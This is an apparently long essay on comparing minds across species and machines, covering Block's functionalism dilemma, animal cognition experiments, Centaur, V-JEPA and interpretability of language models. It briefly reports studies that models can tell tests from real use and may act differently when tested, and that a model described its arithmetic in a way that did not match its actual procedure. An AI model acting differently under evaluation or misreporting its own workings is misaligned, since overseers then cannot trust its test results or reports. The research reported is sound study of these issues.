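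No one could have learned from the headlines or the equation that people have separate short-term and long-term stores, because the chance of needing a word is the same however many stores a mind has. The evidence for separate stores came from patients like HM and KF. As with Sternberg's averages, the match between the curves doesn't establish how any one person forgets. If everyone's memories faded by a constant fraction each day, but at a different rate for each person, the *average* curve could still drop quickly and then level off, as the curve for the headlines does.

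## When may a scheme built from human data be applied to animals?

Whether a human scheme of memory applies to scrub jays depends on how much of the scheme they have to match. Jays don't use words, so they can't have a phonological loop, the human short-term store for words, but they do remember things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes experiments in which jays hid food and later avoided searching for worms that had had time to rot. They seemed to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

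### Block's dilemma

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block describes two ways a theory of mind can be wrong. A *chauvinist* theory excludes creatures that have mental states, and a *liberal* theory includes things that don't. He argues that every version of functionalism is one or the other.

Block's example of liberalism is a body that looks human but has a group of little men in its hollow head. Lights show them what the senses are registering, and a card on a notice board shows the system's current state. Each man has one simple job. For example, if the card shows "G" and light 17 comes on, one man presses a certain button and changes the card to "M". Together they carry out a machine table that describes a real person. If mental states are states of such a table, this body is in pain whenever it is in the right state, and Block finds the idea that it would feel anything bizarre.

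Psychofunctionalists can avoid some of this liberalism by taking the roles from detailed human psychology, but then they risk chauvinism. Block imagines Martians who enjoy our films and argue with us in philosophy journals. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the two species' minds work very differently. One species might store more information to save on computation, while the other recomputes things to save on storage. If believing something requires human psychology, the Martians don't believe any of the arguments they publish, a conclusion Block calls crude human chauvinism.

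The same problem arises in describing inputs and outputs. A definition that mentions arms and legs excludes snakes, and one that mentions nerve impulses excludes anything without nerves. A definition that requires only inputs and outputs of some kind includes far too much. Block imagines a rich sheik who gains control of Bolivia's economy and manipulates it until its credits, debits and growth rates affect one another exactly as his sensations, actions and thoughts do. The economy would then have the sheik's functional organisation, but Block takes it as certain that the economy wouldn't have a mind.

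The most obvious reply is to take the roles from a *universal psychology* that covers every creature with a mind. To build one, researchers would need to know which creatures to include. Block allows that they could start with a rough list and improve it as they found generalisations, as geneticists and linguists did. They might end up with a family of belief-like states instead of a single state of belief. Block accepts that the dilemma would disappear if a universal psychology were possible, but he sees no way of knowing whether it is.

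David Lewis offered another reply in 1980. He kept the common-sense role of pain but applied it to one population at a time, so a Martian is in pain if it is in the state that usually plays that role in Martians. His account allows creatures with unfamiliar insides to be in pain, but it relies on common-sense roles, which Block thinks are too loose.

The dilemma also affects current research. The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots* points out that theories of consciousness rest largely on data from adult humans, but must also cover infants and animals to explain which systems are conscious. A 2022 review listed 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness.

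### How finely to describe the scheme

Here are three descriptions of short-term memory, from the loosest to the most detailed:

| Description | What fits it |
|---|---|
| It keeps information for a while and then uses it | People, jays, a Coke machine that has taken 50 cents |
| It keeps a few items, and similar items interfere with one another | People, and any animal with the same limits and errors |
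| It keeps words as sounds, and silent repetition refreshes them | People who use spoken language |

All three can be true of the same person. As a definition of a mind, the first would be far too liberal and the third chauvinist. The second is the most useful for comparing species, because only testing can show whether it fits an animal.

The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the case for multiple realisation often depends on mixing levels of detail. One can describe hunger so loosely that people and octopuses share it, and then describe their brains so precisely that the brains are bound to differ. If one described psychology and brains at the same level of detail, people and octopuses might turn out to be alike in both or different in both.

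A researcher who says that an animal "has" some part of the human mind could therefore mean that the two species share

- a capacity, so that both can do the same thing;
- a component, so that both have a part that does the same job;
- a scheme, so that their components and connections match at a stated level of detail.

Even before anyone runs a test, closely related species are more likely to share a component than distantly related ones. Cuttlefish, like jays, seem to keep track of what they ate, where and when. The two lineages separated more than 550 million years ago, so they probably evolved this ability independently, as birds and insects evolved wings. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only six to eight million years ago, so it is much more plausible that they inherited the same component.

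### Success and Morgan's canon

Taylor (2015) writes in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* that for more than a century researchers have compared species mainly by whether they can solve a problem. He calls this *success-testing* and thinks it has produced much debate and little progress.

An animal's success at a task is weak evidence of how it succeeded, because different processes can lead to the same result. A cat that opens a puzzle box may understand the latch, or may have hit it by accident and repeated what worked. The second is a form of *associative learning*, in which an animal learns to connect events with each other, or actions with their results. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* quotes a similar objection to experiments in which pigeons appeared to recognise themselves. The objection is that even if we can train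 an animal, step by step, to copy what another species does, this doesn't show that both do it in the same way.

Failure can be just as hard to interpret. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes a study in which 200 pheasant chicks did three foraging tasks. No chick was consistently better or worse than the others, which suggested that the scores depended mostly on motivation.

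When two or more explanations of an animal's behaviour are plausible, many researchers prefer the one that appeals to "lower" mental faculties. This rule is called *Morgan's canon*, after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. In practice, they often have to rule out associative learning before they can credit an animal with reasoning.

Philosophers have raised several objections to the canon, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reviews:

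- It isn't clear what makes a faculty "lower". The word has covered sensing as opposed to using concepts, and reacting as opposed to conscious thought.
- Simplicity can favour either side. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argue that a single theory, on which chimpanzees understand what others see and want, explains many experiments that would otherwise need a separate learned rule each.
- Associative learning is widespread, which seems a good reason to expect it. But Irina Mikhalevich objects that if researchers assume it whenever the data are ambiguous, it will look more widespread than it is.
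- People overrate their own minds. Cameron Buckner thinks that researchers often compare animals with an idealised human, which makes the animals look worse.

Associative learning has also become a stronger alternative explanation. Halina (2022), in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, argues that a powerful form of it can explain success in standard tests of causal reasoning. If so, it will be very difficult to rule out with more tests of the same kind.

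Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich defend a different reading of Morgan, who explicitly rejected simplicity as a guide. He thought that higher faculties had evolved from lower ones and must therefore be rarer. On this reading, the canon is a claim about what is probable before the experiment, like the starting odds in Bayes' theorem, and strong evidence can outweigh it. It should also count less against crediting a chimpanzee with a higher faculty than against crediting a snail with one, because chimpanzees are closely related to humans, who have the higher faculties.

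### Comparing errors instead of pass rates

Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, propose focusing on *signatures*, their term for errors, biases and other patterns in how an animal processes information. Dawson and Harshman reasoned the same way from the letters that people confuse.

Suppose animals of two species choose between two hidden piles of food, and both species pick the larger pile on 70 per cent of trials. Animals of one species keep a separate record of each item, but only for piles of up to three, and guess if either pile is larger. Animals of the other have a rough sense of quantity, which is more accurate the greater the ratio between the piles. Their scores might look like this:

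| Size of the two piles | Separate records | Rough sense of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 90% | 75% |
| 2 and 3 | 90% | 55% |
| 2 and 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 and 8 | 50% | 75% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

A test that measures only average success would find no difference. Human infants sometimes show the pattern in the middle column. In 2002 Lisa Feigenson, Susan Carey and Marc Hauser let infants of 10 and 12 months choose between two containers of crackers. The infants chose the larger number when it was two against one or three against two, but not when it was four against two. This failure is strange because four and two differ by more than three and two. An animal that failed in the same place would be much more likely to share a component with infants than one that merely preferred more food.

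*Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* reports that great apes reliably keep track of one hidden object, even when it moves, but struggle with more than one. This may be a real difference from humans, or the tests may have been too demanding in other ways.

Some errors are informative because an animal that remembered only the facts wouldn't make them. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025) reports that when nine-month-olds saw an object change places while another person wasn't looking, their pupils responded as though they misremembered the object as being where the other person thought it was. By 18 months, infants looked towards the true location, whatever the other person believed. Researchers have begun to look for the same interference in apes. If they find it, an ape's memory must be affected by what someone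 else has seen.

In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi doubts that signature testing can fully solve the problem, and thinks some of the better success tests already rule out many alternatives. Two processes can produce the same error, just as they can produce the same success. But they are less likely to produce several of the same unusual errors, so signature testing works best when researchers compare many patterns at once.

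### Newly hatched chicks and hidden objects

Infants a few months old have seen many objects pass behind others, so it is hard to tell whether they had to learn that hidden objects continue to exist. But researchers can control everything a chick sees after it hatches. A chick also *imprints*, meaning it becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees early in life and follows it as it would its mother. If the object goes behind a screen, the chick tries to reach it, so researchers can record where the chick walks instead of how long it looks.

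In 2009 Rosa Rugani and her colleagues reared chicks with five identical objects and tested them at three or four days old:

1. The chicks watched three of the objects disappear behind one screen and two behind another. They tended to walk to the screen that hid three.
2. They still did so when the researchers controlled for the objects' total area or the length of their outlines.
3. In a harder version, some objects then moved visibly from one screen to the other. If four were behind one screen and one behind the other, and two moved across, the chick had to allow for 4 − 2 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3. Chicks tended to choose the screen that hid more objects at the end, and the direction of the first or last movements didn't explain their choices.

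Two years later, Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara found that inexperienced chicks, given a choice between two screens, preferred the one large enough to hide the object.

In 2024, Justin Wood, Elizabeth Spelke and others reared chicks in a virtual world. For some chicks, objects jumped to a different place whenever they were out of sight. After thousands of these events, and without ever seeing a hidden object behave normally, these chicks still searched as if hidden objects stay where they are. Chicks that had never seen one object hide another searched the same way.

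These experiments support the idea that chicks and infants share a capacity, since both respond to objects they can't see. They also show that chicks have some component that records hidden objects, and that chicks can develop it without watching objects disappear. But any system that finds hidden objects needs such a record, just as any machine that sells a Coke for two coins must record the first coin. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that chicks and infants track hidden objects in the same way. It also doesn't show that infants are born expecting hidden objects to still exist, because infants may have to learn what chicks inherit.

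Some evidence also suggests that the schemes differ. Chicks search for hidden objects within days of hatching, whereas infants start to search only months after they seem to expect objects to persist. If chicks, like infants, learned about height separately for screens, containers, covers and tubes, and in the same order, that would be better evidence of a shared scheme than success on another task.

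Chicks share a bias with people, who tend to associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right. In an experiment described in *Popular Science*, chicks trained with cards of 20 dots tended to walk to the left when they saw two cards with eight dots each. The article cautions that something other than a mental number line might explain this. In later work described in *Numerical Cognition*, Rugani and colleagues used light to make the two halves of some chicks' brains develop more differently, and the number bias developed along with this difference.

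This illustrates both the promise of signature testing and Razavi's doubt about it. The bias is odd and success at the task doesn't require it, so a shared component seems likely. But psychologists have traditionally attributed the human bias to culture, such as the habit of reading from left to right, which can't explain it in chicks. If they are right, the bias has a different cause in each species.

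### Apes and false beliefs

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to others. Psychologists often test for it with false beliefs, because predicting what a mistaken person will do requires more than knowing where things really are.

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues adapted a test that other researchers had designed for two-year-olds. They showed films to 19 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 7 orangutans and recorded their eye movements. In the films, an ape-like character called King Kong hid in one of two haystacks while a man watched. King Kong then moved to the other haystack, either while the man was watching or after the man had gone, and finally left. When the man came back, he walked towards the middle without showing which haystack he would search.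 The researchers noted which haystack the ape looked at first.

The two versions of the film separate three things an ape might expect:

| The man will search | King Kong moved while the man watched | King Kong moved while the man was away |
|---|---|---|
| Where King Kong first hid | First haystack | First haystack |
| Where King Kong last hid | Second haystack | Second haystack |
| Where the man last saw him | Second haystack | First haystack |

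In a second experiment King Kong stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. The results were as follows:

| | Haystacks | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Apes in the experiment | 40 | 30 |
| Apes that looked at either place | 30 | 22 |
| Apes that looked first where the man believed the target was | 20 (67%) | 17 (77%) |

If the apes had looked at random, a result at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten with the haystacks and one in sixty with the boxes. All but one of the apes in the second experiment had also taken part in the first, so the 52 looks across the two experiments aren't independent. The combined results for the 29 apes that did both experiments showed a clear preference for the expected place.

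An ape could also pass by using a rule, such as "people look for things where they last saw them", without any idea of belief. Krupenye and colleagues accept that this could, in principle, explain success in every test in which an object changes places. Kano and colleagues (2019) made this explanation less plausible in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*. They used a barrier that was either opaque or see-through but looked the same from afar, as Discover Wildlife explains. Apes learned from their own experience which kind it was, then watched someone hide an object while an actor was behind a barrier that looked the same. Where the apes looked depended on whether they had found the barrier to be see-through.

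A defender of rules could reply that the apes used their own view to judge what the actor had seen, and then applied the same rule. But a state that records what someone else has seen, and is used together with his goal to predict where he will go, plays much of the role of a belief attribution. A functionalist therefore can't dismiss it just by calling it a rule.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested instead that general features of the films, such as movement, drew the apes' attention to one side. The researchers tested this by replacing the characters with inanimate shapes, and the apes no longer showed a significant preference for the correct place. But the apes also made far fewer anticipatory looks, so the shapes may have given them less reason to predict anything.

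### The trouble with the human half

The comparison also needs reliable results from humans. Several laboratories have failed to replicate the original findings with toddlers and older children, and some have failed with adults. The ManyBabies network therefore began with a simpler question, whether people's eye movements show that they expect someone who knows where a target is to act differently from someone who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports the results for 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. Adults distinguished knowledge from ignorance, but toddlers did not do so as predicted. Toddlers in pilot studies had, however, anticipated where someone would go to reach a goal.

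The ManyBabies experiment didn't test false beliefs, and toddlers may understand more than their eye movements show. But the experiment removes a good reason for saying that apes have the *same* early component as toddlers, because researchers no longer have a dependable pattern in toddlers to compare with the apes.

Other tests suggest a difference between apes and humans. Chimpanzees have repeatedly failed false-belief tests in which they must choose where to look for food, while children usually begin to pass comparable tests after the age of four. The evidence from pointing is mixed. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported that bonobos pointed to hidden food more often for a partner who didn't know where it was. In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin replies with an experiment that tested more participants in an unfamiliar situation.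 Apes and human infants both adjusted their pointing, but only infants used it to give more relevant information to partners who were ignorant or mistaken.

The eye-tracking experiments are therefore reasonable evidence of one capacity in apes, anticipating what someone will do from what that person has seen. Human adults have this capacity too, and recent common ancestry makes it plausible that the same component produces it in both, but the looking data don't establish that. The data give even less support to a shared scheme, because apes that anticipate where a mistaken person will search still don't seem to use that information when they choose where to find food.

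## What can the method show about artificial systems?

Common ancestry makes it plausible that an ape and a person share a component. A language model has no ancestor in common with people, so any likeness must come from its design or its training. Researchers therefore need better evidence than a good test score before concluding that a model works the way a person does.

### Block's look-up-table machine

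In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. It works like this:

1. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. The list is finite, because people can type only so much in that time.
2. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the second sentence.
3. The judge replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one, and types the fourth.

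Block thought this machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. A clerk could run a Coke machine in the same way. Instead of keeping a coin in a saucer, he writes down every coin he has received and looks up the whole sequence in a book. For 20 coins of two kinds, the book needs 1,048,576 entries, while the table for the two-state machine has four. Customers get the same drinks and change with either method until the sequence of coins is longer than any in the book.

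Nobody could build the talking version. With 1,000 sensible sentences to choose from at each of 20 turns, there are 10⁶⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Block could accept this, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as just the capacity to give sensible replies. Under that definition, even a table too large to build would be intelligent.

The size of the lookup table matters more to someone studying a real system. A language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers can't store a reply to every possible conversation, so if it handles many new questions well, it must be using some more compact procedure. But it could still have memorised the answers to particular questions, including those in a psychologist's test.

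### Why trained systems need extra care

Comparing errors works well with animals because an animal is unlikely to share several odd errors with people by accident. But language models learn from text that people wrote, which contains people's errors and many descriptions of them. One famous problem describes Linda, a woman who was politically active as a student, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model might give the same wrong answer because it learned the pattern from text, whatever causes people to make the error.

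The test itself may even have been in the model's training data. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found that GPT-3 did about as well as people, or better, on many textbook psychology problems, but that small changes to the wording could make its answers much worse. Researchers therefore prefer new problems, or old ones with a new story and the same structure.

Recent models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, a problem that doesn't arise with infants or jays.

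In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone warned that a machine may fail because of the test rather than because it lacks the capacity, so failures need as much care to interpret as successes. One of his examples is a picture of a panda altered slightly so that a vision program labels it a gibbon. People aren't fooled, but that may be because their eyes can't register the alteration. The difference could then lie in what the two systems receive rather than in how they recognise pandas. Firestone recommended placing comparable limits on people and machines and giving each a suitable version of the task. Psychologists had made the same point about Piaget's hidden-object searches, which infants may fail because they can't yet organise a reach.

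### Binding errors in vision-language models

In 2024 Declan Campbell and colleagues gave Treisman's kinds of display to several vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and measured accuracy instead of response time. The models could find an item with a unique colour however many other items surrounded it, but when only a combination of features distinguished the target, they did worse as items were added. They also made more mistakes in describing scenes of coloured shapes when the shapes shared features in ways that allowed wrong pairings of colour and shape.

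This resembles the human pattern, but the models had no time limit and made no eye movements, so several explanations of the human results can't apply to them. The likeness suggests that a system risks mixing up objects whenever it represents many of them with the same limited set of features, whether or not it has anything like Treisman's attention.

In 2025 Rim Assouel, Campbell and others looked for the cause inside such models. They found internal indices that mark an object's position regardless of its colour or shape, and that the models use to keep each object's features together. They traced binding errors to failures in these indices. Treisman had proposed a map that records where something is but not what it is. The indices have a similar function, although nothing in them corresponds to attention moving from place to place. Measuring only the models' accuracy would not have revealed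 this similarity or this difference.

### Impossible films

In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues gave violation-of-expectation tests to V-JEPA, a model that learns from ordinary videos by predicting their hidden parts. It predicts its own internal summary of those parts rather than individual pixels. They measured its surprise as the difference between the summary it predicted and the one it computed from what came next. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and counted a success when surprise was higher for the impossible one.

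IntPhys is a set of films with a design that critics of the infant experiments would approve of. In one physically possible film, a ball is present before and after a screen briefly hides part of the scene. In another, there is no ball. The makers swap the second halves of these films to produce two impossible ones, in which a ball vanishes or appears behind the screen. The possible and impossible films therefore contain the same images, so a preference for balls or for empty scenes can't produce the right answer.

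V-JEPA was right about 98 per cent of these pairs, but only about 60 to 70 per cent of those in two other collections. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that answered questions about the films, did little better than chance. A version of V-JEPA trained on only a week of video did better than chance.

So a system can learn to expect hidden objects to persist without an inborn rule to that effect. This weakens one argument for core knowledge in infants, that nothing could learn such an expectation from experience alone. It doesn't show that infants learn it, and the chicks that Wood and Spelke reared apparently didn't need to. V-JEPA's grasp of objects also isn't very general. Later in 2025 Florian Bordes and colleagues released IntPhys 2, which has more complex scenes, and most of the models they tested performed at chance while people were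 almost perfect.

### Centaur

Researchers usually test models against human data after training them for something else. Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), instead trained a model called Centaur directly on human data. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and what the person chose. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, solely to predict people's choices.

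They held out a tenth of the participants for testing and also tested on experiments that weren't in Psych-101. The table shows the typical probability each model gave to what people did, converted from the log-likelihoods in the paper. Scores tend to be lower when people have more options.

| | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
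| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also produced human-like behaviour when it continued from its own choices instead of a person's. In a gambling task it earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored the uncertain option about as much as they did. In economic games, it predicted human players well (64 per cent correct) and artificial players badly (35 per cent), as people had.

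The second row of the table comes from the *two-step task*, which psychologists use to distinguish two ways of learning. A player chooses one of two rockets. Each usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30 per cent of the time. On the planet, the player asks one of two aliens for treasure. Suppose the player takes the first rocket, lands on the second rocket's usual planet and finds treasure there. A player who repeats choices that led to treasure will take the first rocket again. One who uses a mental map of where the rockets go will take the second, because it usually flies to the planet with the treasure. Some people learn the first way, some the second, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated runs contained all three patterns, even though it was trained only to predict the next choice.

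### What Centaur's success explains

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur's makers committed a category error. On this view, they modelled behaviour but not cognition, because they propose no mechanism by which people choose. The same training could fit data from any domain, including data that didn't come from people. Predicting a person's next choice accurately is still useful, but it doesn't show what in the person produced that choice.

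Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found the same underlying inference in many papers about neural networks. Its first premise is that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do. The second is that a particular model correlates, and the conclusion is that this model does what humans do. The first premise also implies that a model that doesn't do what humans do doesn't correlate with them. Anyone who believed it would therefore have to conclude, when a network labelled a panda as a gibbon, that the network did not correlate with people after all. Researchers hardly ever conclude this and instead say that the network needs more work, which suggests that they don't really accept the premise.

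Some critics tested Centaur outside the conditions of its training. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. The recall result is telling because Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur, contains a digit-span experiment. Centaur can predict when a person will forget without having a limited short-term memory itself.

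*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports another test. Researchers at Zhejiang University took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and changed its input in three ways:

| Input | Tasks on which Centaur still beat the specialised models |
|---|---|
| Instructions removed | 4 of 4 |
| Instructions replaced by an order always to answer "J" | 4 of 4 |
| Everything removed except the person's choices | 2 of 4 |

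They concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat the last choice. The third result best supports this conclusion. The second is weaker evidence, because the text still showed that the person was not always answering "J", and the sensible prediction was that the person would continue as before. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered inputs, so it was making some use of the instructions.

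Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed criticism in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They describe an *ascription fallacy*, which is to explain a machine by the theory that explains humans because the machine matches human performance. They call Centaur's makers functionalists for this reason, but they mean people who are content with matching inputs and outputs, whereas functionalists in the usual sense also care about the states in between.

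Da Pelo and colleagues scored Centaur against four features that theories of the two-step task attribute to people: adjusting expectations after each reward, planning with a map of where the rockets go, holding information until the outcome, and having a small memory. Centaur got credit only for holding information, so it scored 0.17 out of 1 for structure. It scored 0.96 for matching human performance and 0.42 overall. The overall score ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 depending on the weights used.

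These scores depend on some debatable decisions. Centaur got no credit for adjusting its expectations because its parameters don't change during the task. But it reads the whole session so far before each choice, so it could keep a running estimate in its temporary activity, and where the estimate is kept doesn't matter to a functionalist. Centaur got no credit for planning because nobody built an explicit map into it. But Istvan Berkeley found rules of logic in a network that nobody had built them into, so Centaur could have a map that nobody built in.

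They also tested whether ordinary language models could match Centaur on the two-step task without its special training. They gave five models information about the task's rewards and sampled 150 answers for each of 300 decisions. The models' typical probability of making the human choice ranged from 56 to 58 per cent, close to Centaur's 60, although the two figures were estimated differently. Without the reward information for the current trial, two of the models fell to 50 or 51 per cent, which is close to guessing. People don't yet know the trial's reward when they choose a rocket, so I doubt that the near-match shows much about what Centaur's training added.

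Binz and colleagues also reported that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain activity better after training. Da Pelo and colleagues replied that high correlations are easy to get. They had ordinary models write down predicted activity for 14 brain regions, and report that these predictions also correlated highly with human data. They first showed the models an example of such a pattern, so the comparison is not direct evidence about Centaur's internal states. But it suggests that such a correlation can arise from the usual balance of activity between regions, without any similarity in how the model and the brain work.

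Centaur may be more useful to the bottom-up method as a benchmark than as a scheme. Psychologists rarely know how much of the unexplained variation in people's choices is noise. If Centaur predicts choices that a simple theory can't, the theory has missed a regularity. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how researchers use such cases to revise a readable model of a task step by step until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) extends the approach to individuals by giving a model a person's choices in one task and testing how well it predicts the same person's choices in another. If it predicts them well, the two tasks may depend on a common component, or the person may just have a habit, such as avoiding risk, that affects both.

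### Reading and altering internal states

Researchers can reset a language model, copy it exactly or remove a single connection, none of which psychologists can do with a person. This removes several of the method's usual difficulties. Moore's observer needed a second identical machine to find out which state his had started in, and a researcher can make as many copies of a model as she likes. If she damages two copies of one network, she can be certain that they had the same organisation beforehand, while a neuropsychologist has to assume this about KF and HM.

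In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used such methods on one of its models. They had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that internal activity representing Texas came before the answer, "Austin". When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step. No list of questions and answers could establish that, since a model might simply have stored the link from Dallas to Austin.

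Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One route computed the approximate total while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This explanation matched human writing about addition better than the model's own procedure. Sternberg's participants likewise did not know how they searched a list. Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the cases they tried.

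In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like set of representations in language models. The term "workspace" comes from *global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. On his theory the mind has many specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them.

"Workspace-like" covers several claims that need different evidence. Reading a representation shows only that the information is present, and a model may contain information that it never uses. Altering the representation is a better test of whether the model uses it. Suppose that replacing "Texas" with "California" changes the model's answer in the right way whether it has to name the capital, a neighbouring state or the first letter. One representation is then available to several processes, which is the part of the theory that this kind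 of intervention can test most directly. To show that the workspace is limited, researchers would have to find that contents compete for room in it. To show that it is necessary, they would have to block it and find that the information can't get through by another route. A large alteration might also push the model into an internal state it would never reach by itself, and its behaviour there would be weak evidence of its normal organisation. Even if all these tests gave positive results, they would leave open whether the model experiences anything, unless global workspace theory is true and applies to machines.

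### Belief and desire in language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing systems have beliefs and desires on most philosophical theories of what those are. They have in mind *language agents*, which combine a language model with a memory and a program for making plans. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each resident works like this:

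1. The program writes what the resident observes into a file, in English sentences.
2. The language model rates how important each memory is and picks out the relevant ones.
3. It draws general conclusions about the resident's values and relationships, and these go into the file too.
4. It makes a plan for the day from all this and revises the plan when something happens.

One resident's file began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She went round the town inviting the others, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the sentence about the party to be her desire and the sentences about what she has observed to be her beliefs, and go through the theories in turn:

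| What belief and desire are | Does the resident have them? |
|---|---|
| Dispositions to act so as to get what one wants if one's beliefs are true | Yes |
| Whatever makes sense of the behaviour as rational | Yes |
| Inner representations with meaning and the right causal powers | Yes |
| States that fit common-sense platitudes about belief and desire | Yes |
| Dispositions that include conscious experiences | Perhaps only a borderline case |
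| States that play the roles described by human psychology | Perhaps not |

Fodor's version of the third theory fits surprisingly well. He required states that can be true or false, cause behaviour, and mostly obey the generalisations of common sense, and a sentence in the file meets all three requirements.

Psychofunctionalists have a reason to resist, because they take the roles from scientific psychology. In people, memories weaken with time, interfere with similar ones and grow stronger with practice. A sentence in a text file does none of this unless someone programs it to. If such facts are part of what makes a state a belief, the resident has no beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some philosophers would call this chauvinism, as Block did when the same reasoning implied that his Martians had no beliefs.

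A psychofunctionalist could answer by using a coarser description, on which a belief is any lasting record that guides many different actions. They would then have to show that the file does this. Its makers intended the sentences to work as beliefs, but the language model also has information from its training. If the file contains the sentence "The café is closed on Mondays" and the model still generates plans for Monday lunches there, the sentence isn't playing the role of a belief. A researcher could change sentences one at a time and check whether the resident's plans, answers and reactions all change to match. The Valentine's party alone is weak evidence, since the model was presumably trained on many descriptions of parties and could have relied on those instead of the file.

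### Cognition, consciousness and moral status

Whether a system has beliefs is a separate question from whether it has experiences, and neither settles whether it matters morally how we treat it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument about wellbeing illustrates this. If wellbeing consists of pleasure, and pleasure is a kind of feeling, then language agents probably have none. But if it consists of getting what one wants, an agent with desires might have wellbeing without feeling anything. So people who agree completely about how the resident is organised can still disagree about what anyone owes her.

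Two works of September 2026 take up the question of consciousness. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish five levels at which one can describe a system:

1. what it does;
2. what it computes, and how;
3. how its physical parts actually affect one another;
4. how it works as a living body that keeps itself going;
5. how that body and its surroundings work together.

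They assume that a system's experience depends on its organisation, so that two systems with the same organisation at the critical level would have the same experience. Theories of consciousness disagree partly about which level is critical. Global workspace theory places it at the second level, while *integrated information theory*, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure, places it at the third.

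For each level Chandaria and colleagues list signs that a system has what is needed, and they combine this evidence with a judgement of how likely each level is to be the critical one. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Two people agree about everything a language model does and contains, but an optimist thinks that computation is probably what matters and a sceptic thinks that it probably isn't:

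| Level | Chance that the model has what is needed | Optimist's weight | Sceptic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 90% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Computation | 60% | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| The other three together | 1% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Overall chance that it is conscious | | 60% | 14% |

Their illustrative assessments of current language models range from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, depending on the weights and on how one reads the evidence. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the results are to assumptions and is not an estimate. The same model gives sensible results for a human and a thermostat, but nearly everyone already agreed on those cases.

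Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, start from human data instead. They take functionalism as a working hypothesis and ask how being aware of a piece of information changes the way people can use it. Suppose people guess equally well where a faint light appeared whether or not they report seeing it. If they can use the light to direct their attention only when they are aware of it, the difference isn't simply due to having less information when they are unaware.

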